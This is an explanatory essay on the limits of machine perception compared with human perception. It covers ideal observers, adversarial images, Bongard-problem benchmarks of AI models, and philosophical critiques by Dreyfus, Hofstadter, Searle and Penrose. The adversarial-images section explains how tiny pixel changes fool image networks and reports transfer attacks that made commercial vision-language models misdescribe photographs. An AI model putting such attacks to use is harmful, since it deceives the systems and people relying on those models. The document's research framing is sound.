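Some signals are ambiguous. Suppose 2% of the characters on a pile of forms are so smudged that a 1 looks the same as a 7, and 60% of these were written as 1s and 40% as 7s. If nothing else on the form helps, the best policy is to read every one as a 1, which is wrong 40% of the time. No reader, human or machine, can get the overall error rate below 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error or irreducible error.

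The minimum depends on what information the reader has. The Czech teenager's assistants can lip-read to resolve sounds that are ambiguous in a recording. A machine might do the same, but only if it has a camera.

For simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible performance and compare people with it. A program that achieves this performance is called an ideal observer. In 1995 Bosco Tjan and colleagues showed people computer-generated pictures of a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each from eight viewpoints, under random visual noise. The ideal observer had all 32 possible pictures and the statistics of the noise. It calculated how probable the noisy image would be for each picture, added up the probabilities for each object, and chose the object with the highest total, which gives the highest possible accuracy.

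People had an efficiency of only 3% to 8%, meaning that the ideal observer needed only that fraction of the signal energy to do equally well. At 5%, a person needs 20 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or about 4.5 times as much contrast. A machine could therefore be far better than people on this task without reaching the limit. Nobody can make the same calculation for ordinary photographs, because nobody can write down the exact probability of every image that a chair might produce.

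### Images designed to fool a machine

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image networks give wrong answers by changing photographs too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered photographs adversarial images. In the best-known example, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda. After a tiny change to every pixel, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

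Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the large number of pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, and a unit adds them up with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each value by 0.007, less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels, always in the direction that raises the sum:

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

That can be enough to change the answer. If the changes went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03. This is why networks can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

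Adversarial images would be a barrier in principle if every accurate classifier had to be vulnerable to them. Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018 that such images are unavoidable under certain assumptions about how images are spread through the space of possible pixel values. Real photographs don't seem to meet those assumptions. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. For any two training images from different categories, at least one colour value differed by more than 0.2, about seven times as much as a standard attack is allowed to change it. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on such images is therefore mathematically possible.

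Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under broad conditions, a network needs many more weights to fit its training data smoothly, so that small changes in the input have small effects, than to fit it at all. The number of weights grows by a factor of roughly the number of independent ways the images can vary. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that had been altered to fool the network, while the best networks got nearly 100% of the ordinary images right. They estimated that scaling up would eventually raise the 74% to about 90%, but that getting far beyond 74% this way was impractical. In a small test, people also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label was no longer correct.

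Large vision-language models have the same problem. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li, Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues altered photographs so that leading commercial models would describe something else, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They designed the changes using openly available networks, without access to the commercial ones, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

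People are not completely immune to such changes. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the picture altered to look like a cat to a network, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels. The effect on networks is far stronger, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because an attacker can calculate how every pixel affects a network but not how it affects a brain. Chong Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2022, when they designed image changes to disturb individual neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The neurons were about as sensitive as units in networks trained to resist attacks.

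## Does recognising things require an understanding that machines cannot have?

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that people recognise things by understanding them, in a way that machines can't. Most of these arguments apply only to one way of building machines, or imply only that human-level recognition will take a long time. John Searle and Roger Penrose made arguments that apply to all computer programs, but neither showed that a program must recognise things less accurately than people.

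### Dreyfus on rules and bodies

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus (1992) is a later edition, called *What Computers Still Can't Do*. It begins with AI research from 1957 to 1967, including work on pattern recognition. Most AI programs of that period followed rules that people had written. His argument against them runs roughly as follows:

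1. People recognise things with the help of context, bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. Nobody can turn these into a complete set of rules, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies.
3. A computer can only follow such rules.
4. Therefore, a computer can't recognise things as people do.

To see the problem with rules, suppose a program defines a chair as something made for one person to sit on. A doll's chair is an exception, so the program needs a rule about toys. A bicycle saddle fits the definition but isn't a chair, so the program needs another rule. A tired person looking for somewhere to sit doesn't go through a list of rules like this.

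The evidence so far supports the second premise well. Nobody has written rules that recognise chairs in general, and adding pronunciations such as "gonna" to a recogniser's dictionary barely helped. The third premise is wrong about neural networks. A network follows rules of arithmetic, but none of those rules is about chairs, and nobody has to define a chair before training the network. The argument therefore applies to programs with hand-written rules, not to all machines.

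Dreyfus recognised this difference and thought neural networks more promising, but he noted that any set of examples fits many generalisations. He suspected that a network would choose the same ones as people only if it was very like them. In 1992 he and his brother Stuart told a story, possibly a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in a forest. It had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with and without tanks were taken on different days. In 2007 Dreyfus still thought that human-like intelligence would require a model of a body much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains.

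Networks sometimes generalise differently from people, as when they classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because of its texture. But they have come closer to people without having bodies or needs. The networks that matched people at perceiving three-dimensional shape learned partly from data on how the camera moved. Recordings can therefore supply at least part of what a body contributes to vision.

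### Every possible letter A

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that even recognising a letter could require general intelligence. He was responding to Metafont, a program in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth described letters by parameters such as stroke thickness. Changing the parameters produced new typefaces.

In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter (1982) argued that no set of parameters could capture what makes something an A. He compared the problem to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Adding one of these statements as an axiom still leaves others unproved. Similarly, a designer can study any recipe for making A's and then draw an A that the recipe misses. This analogy doesn't prove his claim, since Gödel's theorem isn't about letters.

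Letters can vary greatly even in a very simple medium. For a later project, Hofstadter restricted letters to 56 short line segments on a grid of 21 points. Each segment is either on or off, which allows 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) figures. People designed hundreds of versions of each letter on this grid.

Hofstadter argued that people recognise an unfamiliar A by working out what role each part plays. Two rows of dots can stand for the sides, and a gap for the crossbar. He thought this takes the same flexible use of concepts as analogies elsewhere in life, so a machine that could recognise every A would need general intelligence. Hofstadter did not conclude that such a machine was impossible. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) quotes him as seeing "no fundamental reason" why machines could not someday think.

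### Solving a Bongard problem

Hofstadter's favourite examples of this flexibility were the puzzles of Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist who published 100 of them in his book *Pattern Recognition*. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state a rule that separates the two groups. Here is a simple one made for this explanation:

| Left | Right |
|---|---|
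| ● ○ ● | ● ○ △ |
| ▲ ● △ | △ ▲ △ |
| ○ ● ▲ △ ● | ○ |
| ▲ ▲ | ○ ● △ ▲ ○ |
| ● | △ ○ |
| ● ○ ▲ ○ ● | ○ ○ ● |

Every picture on the left has more solid shapes than outlined ones, and every picture on the right has fewer. To find this rule, a solver has to stop looking at individual shapes and compare two quantities. A solver might first guess that the left pictures all contain a circle, but the fourth contains only triangles. The left pictures do all contain a solid shape, but so does the first picture on the right. The number of shapes doesn't work either, because both sides have pictures with one, two, three and five shapes.

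Bongard's problem 27 has the same rule. In other problems the solver has to notice the direction of a spiral, or the narrow "neck" that joins two parts of a shape. In the last problem, the pictures on one side are different versions of the letter A. No fixed list of features is likely to include everything that might matter, so these problems are a good test of Hofstadter's argument.

### Models against people

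In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave Bongard's problems to eight models and 20 people. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 of the 100. People tried 99 of them and solved about 47 on average, and the best solved 68. When o1 could choose from ten possible answers, it got 91 right, so it often failed to find a rule that it could pick from a short list.

People and o1 also found different problems hard. o1 missed 31 problems that most people solved, and solved 16 that most people missed. None of the models could solve a problem in which the shapes were on the right in some pictures and on the left in others.

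A later system did slightly better than the average person. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose 12 possible rules for each problem and write short programs to test each rule on the pictures. If the rule was that shapes were elongated, for example, a separate procedure adjusted how elongated a shape had to be to count. Claude solved 44 of the 99 problems alone and 51 with this method, compared with about 63 for the top five people. It recognised the letter A but got problem 27 wrong, giving the rule that each left picture contained at least two types of solid shape.

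The problems and their solutions have been online for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the left and right pictures and found little change in accuracy. But in that test they told the model the rule and asked it only to classify pictures, so the result doesn't show whether it had memorised the rules.

New problems avoid this difficulty. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated thousands of them by computer and tested GPT-6-Sol on them. On one set, the model picked the right rule from a list 69% of the time but stated it unaided only 21% of the time. On problems that combined two rules, the figures were 84% and 5%. Another model graded the stated rules and may have rejected some that were valid but unexpected. When GPT-6-Sol was given a rule, 85% of the new scenes it produced followed the instructions, so its main weakness was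 in finding the rule.

Current models do well when they are told what kind of rule to look for. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima showed models one example of an invented creature and a few creatures of other kinds. If the others shared its texture and pattern but not its shape, then shape had to define the new kind. Gemini 4 Argon scored 90% at classifying further pictures, where guessing would give 50%. But its instructions said the answer would be a single shape, texture or pattern. Without this hint, the leading models did substantially worse.

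People can also test their guesses by making new examples. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a game in which players build scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. People won 73.3% of their games, while a system based on GPT-5-mini won 44.5%. People played only some of the games in the full set, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The system also tended to build scenes that gave it almost no information about which rule was right.

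*GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more abstract kind of recognition, inspired by Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A picture might show recursion, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself, and the model had to find a story with the same structure. GPT-5.5 named the pattern in the picture 88% of the time but picked the matching story 72% of the time. Models sometimes chose the wrong story even after correctly naming the pattern in the picture and in every story. The older GPT-5.2 picked the right story 44% of the time, so this ability is improving quickly.

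These results support Hofstadter's view that finding a new concept is harder than applying a familiar one, but they don't show that machines can't find new concepts. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* describes how Hofstadter changed his mind about how far deep learning could go. In a 2023 interview, he said that its progress had shaken some of his core beliefs.

### Does perception need all of intelligence?

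AI researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving all the other problems of AI. The term is modelled on "NP-complete" but has no precise mathematical definition. Some argue that perception is AI-complete because recognising certain scenes requires knowledge of physics, people or culture, and there is no limit to what knowledge a scene might require. On this argument, a machine with fully human-level perception would need general intelligence.

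Even if this is right, it only means that human-level perception can't arrive before general intelligence. To show that it can never arrive, someone would also have to prove that machines can't have general intelligence.

Whether the argument is right depends on how much counts as perception. Hofstadter's Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition describes a range from recognising a red apple on a brown table to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of a disease that she had often cured. Recognising a mess in the back of a car, and then a mess in a friend's love life, falls in between. Recognising the surgeon's irony takes a good understanding of human life, but naming the apple may not.

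Speech recognition is a good test because transcribing a conversation and taking part in one are different tasks. Microsoft's recogniser matched professional transcribers on Switchboard calls in 2016, when voice assistants could handle little more than short requests. Programs that could converse well on almost any subject became widely available only with ChatGPT in late 2022. Levinson had expected the opposite order, but the speech researchers surveyed in 1997 expected accurate transcription decades before convincing conversation.

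Defenders of the AI-complete thesis can reply that the last few errors do require understanding. In *Computers versus Humans*, Pavlidis (2002) points out that in some typefaces "Ill" with a capital I looks the same as the Roman numeral III. People still read it correctly in both "facilities for the mentally Ill" and "The New York Jets won Superbowl III". A program usually can too, by using which words tend to occur together. Another of his examples needs wider context, because a word that a program reads as "dale" is almost certainly "date" in a business letter but may well be "dale" in a poem. A modern language model can take the whole page into account.

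In 2018 the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche concluded from such successes that some abilities that seem to need reasoning are simpler than people had thought. To recognise a dog in a hat, for example, researchers fitted a function, a formula that turns pixels into labels, to a large number of examples. They had expected that a program would need to represent facts about dogs and hats and reason with them. Darwiche also pointed out that many animals see very well without human intelligence.

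Darwiche added that researchers had made some of the tasks easier. For example, a translation of a web page is useful if it conveys the gist, whereas early researchers had wanted programs that understood the text. He doubted that function fitting would work equally well for everything. Current models score poorly on questions about what a picture implies, which suggests that he was right to be cautious and that the AI-complete thesis may be true of some scenes.

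### A pioneer's doubts

Theo Pavlidis had worked on pattern recognition for decades when he wrote in 2002 that machines were likely to remain far behind people for the foreseeable future. He thought the best critique of attempts to build general AI was Dreyfus's, but his own doubts came mostly from engineering.

One problem was getting machines to judge similarity as people do. Asked to choose the odd one out from a circle, a circle with a small notch and an ellipse, most people pick the notched circle. A program that adds up the squared differences between pixels picks the ellipse, because a small notch changes fewer pixels than stretching the whole circle does. Other formulas give the same answer as people for these shapes but fail on more complex ones. Neural networks have reduced this problem by learning which differences matter, although their results still differ from people's judgements.

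Pavlidis also distrusted small tests. Researchers usually tested face recognition on their colleagues and friends, who varied in sex, race and hairstyle and were happy to cooperate. He had never seen a test in which everyone was, for example, a blond, bearded man in his twenties. This criticism was fair, but he was too pessimistic about face recognition, which he thought might remain unsolved whatever progress machines made with other pictures, partly because people have special brain circuits for it. By 2018 the best system rarely failed, even when searching millions of faces.

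His most general argument was evolutionary. Telling edible plants from poisonous ones helped people's ancestors survive, while adding long lists of numbers did not, so people should be much better than computers at noticing subtle visual differences. This may help explain why machines took so long to do tasks that children find easy. But recognising faces must also have mattered for survival, and the best systems now do it better than most specialists.

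Pavlidis also wrote that people's ability to do something is no evidence that computers can, because the two have vastly different abilities. That was a good reason to doubt what the computers of 2002 could do, but it doesn't identify anything in a brain that no machine could have.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued:

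1. The man follows the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program isn't enough for understanding.

He was arguing against the theory that minds are simply computer programs of a certain kind, as he described it in a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books.

One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. Critics say there would then be two systems in one head, only one of which understands Chinese.

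Another reply is that the symbols would have meaning if the program controlled a robot with a camera. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols. In this version, which closely resembles machine vision, the man receives three million numbers, follows the rules and writes "chair", without knowing that the numbers came from a photograph.

Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so his thought experiment can't show that a machine would give worse ones, though he may be right that nobody in this room sees a chair. He also thought that some machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, and denied only that a program is enough for thought.

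### Do brains compute?

The physicist Roger Penrose made a stronger claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that brains do something no computer can do, based on Gödel's theorem:

1. Any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", a true statement that the axioms can't prove.
2. Mathematicians can see that this statement is true.
3. Therefore, no program based on such axioms can capture everything mathematicians can see.
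4. Mathematicians think with their brains, so brains do something that no computer can.

Critics mostly reject the second premise. The Gödel sentence is guaranteed to be true only if the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians can't always tell whether a complicated set of axioms is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument. Mathematicians can prove that the sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, but a program can prove that too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their reasoning may not correspond to any consistent set of axioms.

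Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the brain's special ability comes from quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such effects would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the calculation.

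If Penrose were right, a computer might not be able to simulate a brain. That would weaken one version of the argument from existence, but it would not make recognition impossible for a computer. A program could still, in principle, use a finite table to look up the name of what any photograph of a fixed size shows. Penrose's argument also does not rule out building another kind of machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

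### What the arguments would rule out

| Argument | What it is against, if correct |
|---|---|
| Dreyfus on rules | One method: programs with hand-written rules |
| Dreyfus on bodies | Human-like generalisation by machines very unlike people |
| Hofstadter on the letter A | One method, fixed recipes; also implies delay until machines have flexible concepts |
| Perception is AI-complete | Nothing permanently; implies delay until general intelligence |
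| Pavlidis on similarity, scale and evolution | Nothing permanently; implies high cost and delay |
| Searle's Chinese room | Understanding in any machine merely because it runs a program, however accurate its answers |
| Penrose on Gödel's theorem | All computers as complete models of the mind, but not all machines |
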